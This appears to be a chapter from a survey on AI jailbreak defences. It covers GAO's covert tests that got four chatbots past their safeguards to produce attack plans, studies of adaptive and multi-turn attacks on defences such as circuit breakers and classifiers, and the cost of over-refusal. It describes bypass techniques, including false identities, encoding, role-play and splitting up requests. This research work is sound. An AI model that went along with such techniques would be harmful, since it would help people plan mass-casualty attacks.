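The Amazon report concerned work that defenders do every day. In the spring of 2026, GAO covertly tested the four most used AI platforms in the United States (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) with requests at the opposite extreme, where hardly anyone could have a good reason to want the complete answer. GAO described the tests in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November.

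After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios: an attack meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. GAO labelled the platforms A to D in the published results, so readers can't tell which company's product did what.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary by the founder of a consulting firm, describes more of the procedure. The investigators used individual accounts and posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with published prompts, which failed on all four platforms, and then improvised in response to each platform's answers. They would stop when a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

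All four platforms produced it in less than 12 hours. The investigators triggered a safeguard on every platform, such as a refusal, the removal of information or an account suspension, and got round it with what GAO calls common techniques. Some of the companies responded too late. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the investigators' account after the test had ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the following day. GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were a safeguard or an error.

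The sequence fits earlier evidence that attackers do better when they learn from each refusal. GAO has sensibly kept the successful prompts private, so outsiders can't judge how much the investigators relied on false identities, escalation or persistence.

GAO checked the results through research, site visits and expert interviews. It called a plan viable if a person could probably carry it out with the information provided, which is a weaker claim than saying the attack would succeed. Brinsa notes that GAO could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints. Mascaro adds that investigators found factual errors about the locations in two of the plans, in the Associated Press report *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026).

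GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. The tests are another example of harm assembled from available parts, although here the chatbot assembled them. To measure the time saved, researchers would need to compare people planning with a chatbot to similar people planning without one.

The sample was also very small. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators ran the experiment once on each platform. Even if each attempt had only a 47% chance of success, four independent attempts would all succeed about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The tests therefore can't show that success is nearly certain, or which platform is safest. But even a 47% chance would be far too high for plans of this kind, and a larger sample would not change the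 finding that each platform failed at least once.

The tests also do not show what a typical member of the public could do. The investigators posed as ordinary users, but they were professionals who started with a collection of known attacks and had many hours to work. GAO says the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

Anthropic, quoted by Mascaro, did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it couldn't verify GAO's findings. Google pointed out that the tests had used earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. According to ABC News, all four companies told GAO that they had strengthened their models and safeguards since the spring. Only a repeat of the tests would show whether the same approach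 still works.

### Why single answers and whole conversations get different grades

According to Brinsa, OpenAI told GAO in a letter that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three of them (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. This figure seems to contradict GAO's result, since the agency had obtained a viable plan from ChatGPT.

Both findings can be correct, because one is a rate per answer and the other a rate per test. GAO tested ChatGPT once. If all 325 responses came from that test, 0.9% of the answers failed, but the failure rate per test was 100%. An attacker who needs one crucial piece of information doesn't care how many other answers were acceptable. The lower rate also depends on the length of the conversation, since the same three failures in 30 answers would have made it 10%.

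The plan may also have depended on answers that passed grading. In the example of the twelve suspects, a grader who reads the eleven answers about alibis together will see that they identify the murderer, but one who reads them separately will find each harmless and report a failure rate of zero. Being more accurate would not change the second grader's verdict, because each answer is harmless by itself.

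OpenAI and GAO also used different standards. OpenAI asked whether each response met its policy, while GAO asked whether a person could act on the information as a whole. A policy for dual-use subjects has to permit many answers that would help an attacker slightly, because they help other people more. Under the inequality for B and H, each answer in a conversation can be justified separately even when giving all of them is not, because a complete plan can do far more harm than the sum of what its parts could do alone.

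Grading the whole conversation comes closer to measuring what matters than grading each message separately, but it also makes honest users look more suspicious. Someone writing an essay on a detective novel might ask about every suspect's alibi without ever wanting the assistant to name the murderer. The longer a legitimate project runs, the more information the user collects that could serve another purpose.

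An attacker can also spread the questions over several conversations, accounts or companies. Each company then sees only its own part, so a grader with access to every conversation on one platform could still miss a plan the attacker completed on another.

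## Defences built into the model, and how they fared

Developers can try to make the model itself harder to jailbreak when a request is one they would refuse from anyone. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this since 2023. Some change the model's training, while others change or check the prompt before the model answers. Their inventors usually reported low attack success rates, but several of the best-known defences did far worse once attackers adapted to them.

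### Training on known attacks, and reminders

The most direct defence is further safety fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts that have worked as jailbreaks, pair each with a refusal, and train the model on the pairs. They mix in harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. This protects best against attacks that resemble the training examples. Qi and colleagues' retraining of Llama 2, for example, was far more effective against attacks that supplied the start of the model's answer than against optimised suffixes.

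Adding text to the prompt is cheaper than changing the model's weights. A "self-reminder" places the user's message between instructions to answer responsibly. Xie and colleagues (2023) reported that this cut the success rate of jailbreaks on ChatGPT from 67% to 19%. Robust prompt optimisation (RPO) uses a computer search to find wording that makes the model refuse a collection of attacks. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) reported attack success rates of 6% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama 2 with RPO.

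The added text makes a refusal more likely, but the rest of the prompt, including the attacker's words, also influences the response. Liu and Lin report that their attack, which adapts to a model's apparent personality, got past self-reminders and RPO.

### Filtering odd prompts, and voting on altered copies

Optimised suffixes are gibberish, so a filter can look for prompts that a language model finds hard to predict. The usual measure is perplexity. For a prompt of n tokens it is

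exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(xᵢ | x_<i) ),

where P(xᵢ | x_<i) is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If every token has a probability of 1 in 5,000, it is 5,000. The filter blocks any prompt above a chosen threshold. Jain and colleagues (2023) reported that such a filter caught every suffix from the standard search method. But a well-written cover story has a low perplexity and passes, while an honest user who pastes in an unusual string of data may not.

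Another defence relies on the fact that those suffixes often stop working if a few characters change. SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes several copies of the prompt and randomly alters some characters in each. The model answers every copy, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether to comply. Robey's team reported that the method cut the success rate of optimised suffixes to below 1% on several models. Similar defences paraphrase the prompt instead.

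If a suffix still works on 20% of altered copies and the system makes nine copies, the model complies with a majority of them only about 2% of the time. But if a persuasive story works on 80% of copies, because a few misspellings don't change its meaning, the model complies with a majority about 98% of the time. Majority voting therefore suppresses fragile attacks but makes sturdy ones slightly more reliable. It also requires the model to answer every prompt nine times, including harmless ones.

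### Circuit breakers

Both filtering and voting depend on how an attack is written. Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in 2024, target the model's internal state while it produces harmful text, whatever prompt led to it. The researchers start with a set of harmful answers and a set of ordinary conversations. They keep a frozen copy of the original model for comparison, then train the working copy to minimise two quantities:

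on harmful text: max( 0, cos(h_old, h_new) )

on ordinary text: ‖ h_old − h_new ‖

Here h_old and h_new are the activations of the frozen and working copies on the same text. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Training on the first quantity pushes the model's internal state on harmful text away from what it was, and training on the second keeps everything else the same. If a jailbreak gets the model to start a harmful answer, the altered activations should disrupt it, and the model often produces nonsense instead of a refusal.

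Circuit-breaker training uses no particular jailbreak, so it should also work against new ones. Its protection should not depend on how an answer begins, because it applies throughout the answer. In early tests, none of the attacks that Zou's team tried succeeded against Cygnet, a closed model with circuit breakers.

### Consulting a written policy

Reasoning models made possible another approach, deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024. Developers teach a model the text of a safety policy and train it to reason about that policy before answering.

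The developers first give a model a request together with the relevant part of the policy, and have it write out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which can also see the policy, discards poor examples. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with a judge that checks answers against the policy.

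In principle, reasoning about a policy before answering helps a model handle requests in unfamiliar forms. For example, it can decode an encoded request in its chain of thought and then apply the policy to the plain version. OpenAI reported that its o1 models resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests, which would improve on the usual trade-off between the two.

Later evidence is less favourable. In the open models that Ri and colleagues examined, similar training mostly increased refusals of harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. In *Not All Turns Matter*, an attacker trained specifically against GPT-OSS-20B usually succeeded, although OpenAI had taught the model to reason about its policies.

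### Human attackers over several turns

Most early tests of defences used automated attacks that sent a single message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) instead used experienced professional testers, who could talk to the model for as many turns as they liked. They tested four defences on a small Llama 3 model with 240 harmful requests. Two were versions of circuit breakers, including Cygnet. A third trained the model while disturbing its activations, and the fourth trained it on how its answers should unfold.

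Up to three testers worked on each request, for at most 30 minutes each. They saw only the chat window and couldn't read the model's internal state or write the start of its answer. To count as a success, an attempt had to satisfy the tester, a human reviewer and an automated judge.

The testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests against Cygnet. On the three open defences, their success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate of six automated attacks, even though the combined rate counted a request as a success if any of the six worked. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

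The comparison changed both the attacker, from a program to a person, and the format, from a single message to a conversation. About 92% of the successful attacks used more than one turn, which suggests that the conversation mattered, but Li and colleagues did not test people limited to one message. The testers were also experts, so their 70.4% success rate doesn't show how often ordinary users would succeed.

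The study gives stronger evidence that automated tests can rank defences wrongly. Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better than the open version of circuit breakers, but the testers broke Cygnet more often.

The team also tested machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. On 43 biosecurity questions, the testers' success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the combined automated attacks. They had unlimited time for each question but still succeeded less often than on the 240 ordinary requests. Li's team suggest that attackers may need expertise in the subject to recover technical knowledge, so the result for unlearning is somewhat more encouraging than those for the other defences.

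### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The largest test of published defences came a year later from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted for the defence they target. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work. The methods included reinforcement learning, automated search and a public competition with more than 500 participants.

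Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and circuit breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten were meant to stop prompt injection.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Aimed at | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added or marked text in the prompt | RPO | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| | Spotlighting, repeating the user's request | Injection | Above 95% |
| Further training | Circuit breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
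| | StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Injection | 100%, 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Injection | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | Injection | 71% |
| Checks the attacker can't see | MELON | Injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
| | Data Sentinel | Injection | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

Most of these defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for example, had let through only 2% of a standard set of injections. Participants in the competition beat all 40 challenges. On a selected subset, they collectively succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. However, they attacked only injection defences, so the competition is less relevant to jailbreaks than the headline result suggests.

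For jailbreaks, the study shows that two well-known defences fail against a persistent automated attacker. It did not test deliberative alignment, perplexity filters or voting. The reinforcement-learning attacker made 32 runs of five attempts at each request, and used a score after every attempt to improve, so the 98% and 100% success rates do not mean that almost any single attempt would work. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take.

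Security researchers usually assume a well-equipped attacker who knows the design, since designs leak and computing power gets cheaper. Some defenders might object that real attackers rarely have such resources. Nasr's team accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take an impossible amount of computation, as with good encryption, but argue that a defence that falls to a day's work on rented hardware isn't secure. That standard is reasonable for a defence presented as robust. A developer deciding whether to use a defence also needs to know its cost, because a cheap measure that stops careless attackers can be worthwhile.

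### Why fixed lists of attacks mislead

The original tests of these defences had a common weakness. Researchers usually took a published list of attacks, or ran a standard attack program without adapting it, and reported the share that succeeded. If s(a) is the success rate of attack a, and A is the list, they measured

the average of s(a) over all attacks in A.

An attacker wants

the largest s(a) over every attack that anyone could find.

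If ten prompts on a list of 1,000 always work and the rest never do, the reported success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds one of those ten succeeds every time. The rate can understate the risk even more if the list omits the most effective attack.

Testing a defence against a list of known attacks is even less reliable when developers used a similar list to build it. A low success rate for those attacks may show only that the model has learned to recognise them. RPO's search and ordinary refusal training both start from known attacks, but circuit breakers avoid this problem by training on harmful answers instead of particular jailbreaks. Nasr's team found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. In GAO's covert tests, too, improvised prompts succeeded where published ones had failed.

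Nasr's team make an exception for training in which a program keeps searching for new attacks on the latest version of the model. In image recognition, this is the only kind of training against attacks that has given meaningful protection, and it protects only against the kinds of alteration the search covered. OpenAI's GPT-Red applies the idea to language models by training attackers and defenders against each other.

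Not every developer blocks even known attacks. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every area the group tested.

### How current models compare

FAR.AI got very different results from the newest models of the leading Western companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built new attacks from combinations of 67 known techniques, because they expected companies to have blocked the original wording. On each model, they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five dangerous subjects.

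| Model (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also estimates that finding one universal jailbreak by random combination would cost an attacker $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for each of the two models that withstood the attacks.

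This is the best evidence here that safeguards have improved, since many of the techniques come from published research and online forums where people share what works. But the test excluded attacks that adjust to the model's replies, the kind that broke the 12 defences. It also covered all of each company's safeguards, including any separate filters, so the zeros can't be credited to the model's training alone.

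Contests with human attackers fill part of that gap. The security company Gray Swan held one in November 2026, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 participants and 5.7 million messages. About 2.8% of the messages produced a violation, and only 1,179 participants, roughly a quarter, managed one. The success rate per message ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

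Those rates are far lower than the 70.4% that Li's testers achieved, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Li's team counted the share of requests on which an expert eventually succeeded, whereas Gray Swan counts the share of individual messages that succeed. If every message had an independent 0.3% chance of success, 500 messages would produce at least one violation about 78% of the time, though using an average rate can overstate the effect of repetition. GPT-6.1 Terra is evidently hard to break, but the contest doesn't show that it is unbreakable.

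Refusal training is easier to study in models with downloadable weights, because researchers can run them without a company's filters. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test of 15 such models, whose results the testing company Arena published in December 2026. The models worked as agents, which use software tools as well as writing text. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and ran each one five times in an isolated environment, with no human attacker adapting the wording.

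The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They complied at least once in five runs on 28.8% of requests. If every run had independently had a 15% chance of compliance, that figure would have been about 56%, so the failures were concentrated on particular requests and models.

Models complied 26.9% of the time when they began by using a tool, compared with 2.1% when they began by writing text. This pattern resembles the dependence on opening words in shallow alignment, though models may also be quicker to use tools on requests that they were going to accept anyway. In 29.5% of cases, a model refused only after taking some action. An agent's late refusal can be worse than a chatbot's, because the action may already have had an effect.

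### Why models differ so much

In July 2026 The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reported that Cisco researchers had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The article gave success rates of 8% to 88% across 15 models, but those rates come from a study Cisco published in May and cover many kinds of request, not just biological weapons. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 attacks in longer conversations across all 15 models. They tested the models without the content filters that a finished product might add.

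| Model | Single prompts | Attacks over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Part of the spread in attack success rates comes from how people run a model. Switching on reasoning halved the success rate of longer attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. Ri and colleagues had found that reasoning seldom changed whether open models refused, but they did not test attackers who kept trying over several turns, when a chance to reconsider may be more useful.

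Developers' priorities probably matter too. Cisco observes that models tended to do much worse in longer conversations if their makers publicly emphasised new capabilities, and that the difference was smaller for companies that emphasised safety. This is a loose correlation across a few companies, and comparing versions of a single model gives better evidence. When experts chose the combinations, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. The numbers in the other four subjects stayed similar or rose, so a developer can evidently fix a weakness in one subject without fixing those in others.

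A model's general ability explains less of its resistance to jailbreaks. In longer conversations, attacks succeeded about half as often against GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano as against the larger GPT-5.4. This does not fit neatly with the earlier finding by Panfilov and colleagues that more capable models are harder to jailbreak, though that study measured each model's ability relative to its attacker's.

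The choice of requests also affects the results. Across all the models, longer attacks succeeded on 3.7% of attempts in the bomb threat category and 61.3% in the murder category. The single prompts covered a different mix of requests, including profanity and specialised advice, so the table can't show how much extra turns alone helped the attacker. The different mix may also be why Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did so much better in the longer conversations. Conley and Chang therefore recommend publishing separate rates for each strategy and regime.

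### The cost of refusing more

Any developer could stop every jailbreak by making a model refuse everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) gives this as the reason its new safety index scores models on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Each harmful request has harmless counterparts on similar subjects, and the final score combines the rates for both kinds of request, with more weight on refusing harmful requests.

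The harm done by refusing harmless requests, known as over-refusal, is easy to underestimate because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. A developer retrains a model so that it refuses 99% of harmful requests instead of 95%, but also refuses 5% of harmless ones instead of 2%. In a million requests, the change stops 40 more harmful answers and turns away 29,970 more harmless requests, or about 750 for each harmful answer it prevents. That trade-off may be well worth making if the harmful answers would help someone build biological weapons, but not if they would only be insults.

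Restrictions usually affect harmless requests most when they closely resemble dangerous ones, and the people who send them may be doing important work. According to The Next Web, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak.

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) measures both kinds of error with 542 biology prompts written by specialists, who sorted them into topics that models should restrict, topics that only verified researchers should get help with, and topics open to everybody. One Anthropic model's score for answering benign prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026, after the model had been released. A change in the model or in the filters around it could have caused the jump. Either way, a test at launch would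 have understated how much help biologists could get with benign questions from the same product a few weeks later.

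## Classifiers that watch the conversation

A company can change the filters around a model without retraining the model. Such filters also provide the strongest evidence that technical defences can work. The most thoroughly tested are Anthropic's, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks from helping people without scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which is a narrower goal than stopping every harmful answer. Making such a weapon takes many steps. A novice needs detailed, correct help with most of them, and usually can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A filter might therefore prevent the harm even if some answers got through.

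### From written rules to a filter

Like Constitutional AI, the method starts from written principles, here a list of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. It includes permitted subjects so that the classifier doesn't block harmless questions that use the same vocabulary.

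A language model trained only to be helpful then writes examples of both permitted and forbidden requests and answers. The developers translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent further attacks. They fine-tune the classifiers on the resulting examples and on ordinary harmless text. If a new danger appears, they can edit the list and generate new examples instead of waiting to collect real ones.

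The original system had two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer. After each token of the answer, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off once the estimate passed a threshold. Sharma's team trained it mainly by minimising

−Σₜ [ y · log pₜ + (1 − y) · log(1 − pₜ) ],

where pₜ is the estimate after t tokens, and y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Every token adds to the loss, so the classifier does best by recognising a harmful answer early. That matters because users read along as the model writes. If the reading assistant has got as far as "The murderer was", the system has to stop it before the name.

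Checking the answer with a separate classifier avoids several weaknesses of safety training. The classifier scores every token, so an attacker gains little by dictating the opening words. It also never receives the prompt, so a false identity, flattery or an unreadable suffix can't influence it directly. The attacker has to make the model write something that looks harmless to the classifier but is still useful to the attacker.

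### Two months of paid attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 actively took part. They had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a single technique that got answers to all ten. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months, though this figure relies partly on their own reports and the total could be as low as about 3,200.

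None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions, and only nine answered more than six. When Sharma's team required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six even with all their reports combined. Many of the best results came from exploiting the grading. Some participants reworded a question until little harm was left in it, and others produced very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points. One apparent success was due to a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

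The prototype was far too strict to use because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The programmer Simon Willison also criticised the target, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Such partial successes were common, with more than 30 reported on the easiest question and four on the hardest.

Sharma's team reply with a simple model of a multi-step project. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, roughly the rate for the team's most successful participant, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. It is also less reassuring if the attacker already knows nine of the steps and needs help with only one, which is closer to the case that worried Willison.

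For everyday use, the team trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of permitted subjects. These cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. But these tests had no human attackers adjusting to the defence, and automated tests of that kind had made many earlier defences look stronger than they were.

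### What the public challenge broke

In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone try to get a system guarded by its classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post accompanying the paper, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours over seven days and held more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that.

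One of the four had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline one that needed substantial changes for some questions and worked on the last question only after the attacker supplied parts of the answer. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their techniques did not meet the contest's definition of universal. The most successful methods included encoding the text, role-play and replacing suspicious words with harmless ones.

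Anthropic points out that the contest made attacks easier in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and patched the weaknesses those users found. Both points are fair, but a well-funded group could spend far longer than a week and would have more at stake than prize money.

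### Judging the question and answer together

Anthropic continued its testing in May 2025, when it began paying people to attack the classifiers around Claude Opus 4 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that the original design missed. In one, attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material and had the model reassemble them. In the other, they had the model disguise its answer. For example, a reader might tell the assistant to call the murderer "the lighthouse", and a classifier that checks only the answer would process only a remark about a lighthouse.

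These disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on a set of very hard science questions, but 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham's team because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model even less.

They replaced the two separate checks with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It made successful attacks rarer but needed 50% more computing than the pair it replaced. To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front, which passes suspicious exchanges to the stronger one. Because the first classifier never refuses anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

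The cheapest front stage is an activation probe, a small formula applied to numbers that the model has already computed. While the model writes, the probe calculates

p = σ( w · a + b ),

where a is the list of activations from all the model's layers at the current token, and w and b are values learned from examples. As before, σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The list w is a direction in the space of activations, much like the refusal direction, but here developers use it to measure the model's internal state and not to change it. For an open model with 27 billion weights, the team estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

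A simple probe trained this way makes two kinds of mistake, which the team reduced by changing the training. A single odd word can trigger it, so the team averaged its scores over 16 tokens. It can also learn to score harmless openings as harmful, because many harmful answers begin with a harmless paragraph but are labelled harmful throughout. The team gave most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so it was not penalised for scoring the opening as harmless.

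The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two separate classifiers. Anthropic also argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal state than its words, though this probably depends on the attack. In the small Llama model that Chua and colleagues studied, role-play left the internal signal of harm active, so a probe could detect it, but requests disguised as computer code suppressed the signal.

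In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% to the classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Computing cost, compared with the original | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
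|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Cheap exchange classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.51 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the finished system. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The system adds about 1% to the cost of running a large model.

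The vulnerability rates rest on very few events. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The evidence for a general improvement is stronger. The three newer designs had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, although the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

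The reduction in refusals is also smaller than Anthropic's figure of 87% suggests. That figure compares the new rate with the 0.38% measured in 2025. The new rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham's team list for the original design.

A system can have a universal jailbreak even if bounty participants don't find one. Participants didn't find one against the design with two exchange classifiers, but experts working outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

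### What 0.05% means at scale

A refusal rate of 0.05% matters because harmful requests are even rarer. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful exchanges | 95 | 5 |
| 9,999,900 harmless exchanges | about 5,000 | about 9,994,900 |

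Only about one in 54 blocked exchanges is harmful. For at least half of all blocks to be correct, the classifier could wrongly block no more than about one in 105,000 harmless exchanges. A false-positive rate of 0.38% would result in 38,000 wrong blocks a day.

The classifier is still useful, since it stops 95 harmful exchanges and lets 99.95% of harmless ones through. But a company shouldn't treat a single block as proof that a customer is dangerous.

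Wrong blocks are also more common on some subjects than others. Sharma's team found that their classifiers raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. If one exchange in 100 concerned biology or chemistry, and all 5,000 wrong blocks occurred there, 5% of exchanges on those subjects would be wrongly blocked, a hundred times the published average.

### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

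A classifier produces a score, and the developer sets the threshold at which a request is blocked. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic made its safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose, much wider than in any earlier release. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, so users still got an answer.

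The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a dangerous request scores 0.9 and rewording it lowers the score to 0.6. The reworded request gets past a threshold of 0.7 but not one of 0.3. A borderline request that starts at 0.5 could get past both thresholds after the same rewording, but it would do much less harm. The protection fails if an attacker finds a wording that lowers every score to near zero, as a universal jailbreak would.

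Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the first two, which are prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and professional testers do, such as breaking into a network. They also block a large fraction of the third group, low-risk requests such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. The fourth group, which includes ordinary debugging, should get through, though the classifiers block some of it because they are set with a safety margin.

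One of these boundaries is particularly hard to apply. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to avoid finding flaws that no other widely available model could find, but still do much of the easier work. A request to check code doesn't show how hard its flaws are to find, so a classifier may have little evidence until the model has found one.

The classifier that Anthropic added after the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variations. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which affects programmers who have never tried to jailbreak anything.

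A company can substantially change what a classifier blocks after a model's release. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked because Anthropic's tests indicated that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's rules over several weeks, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Switches to the weaker model, Claude Opus 5, on biology questions fell by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 about lab results and symptoms, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. The announcement says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate.

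The next version loosened the cybersecurity rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session for programmers. Part of that drop comes from the looser rules, which now allow Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, the activity at the centre of the June dispute. It still hands over requests to write code that exploits vulnerabilities. Fewer blocks can therefore mean a more accurate classifier, more permissive rules, or both.

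### What the classifiers don't cover

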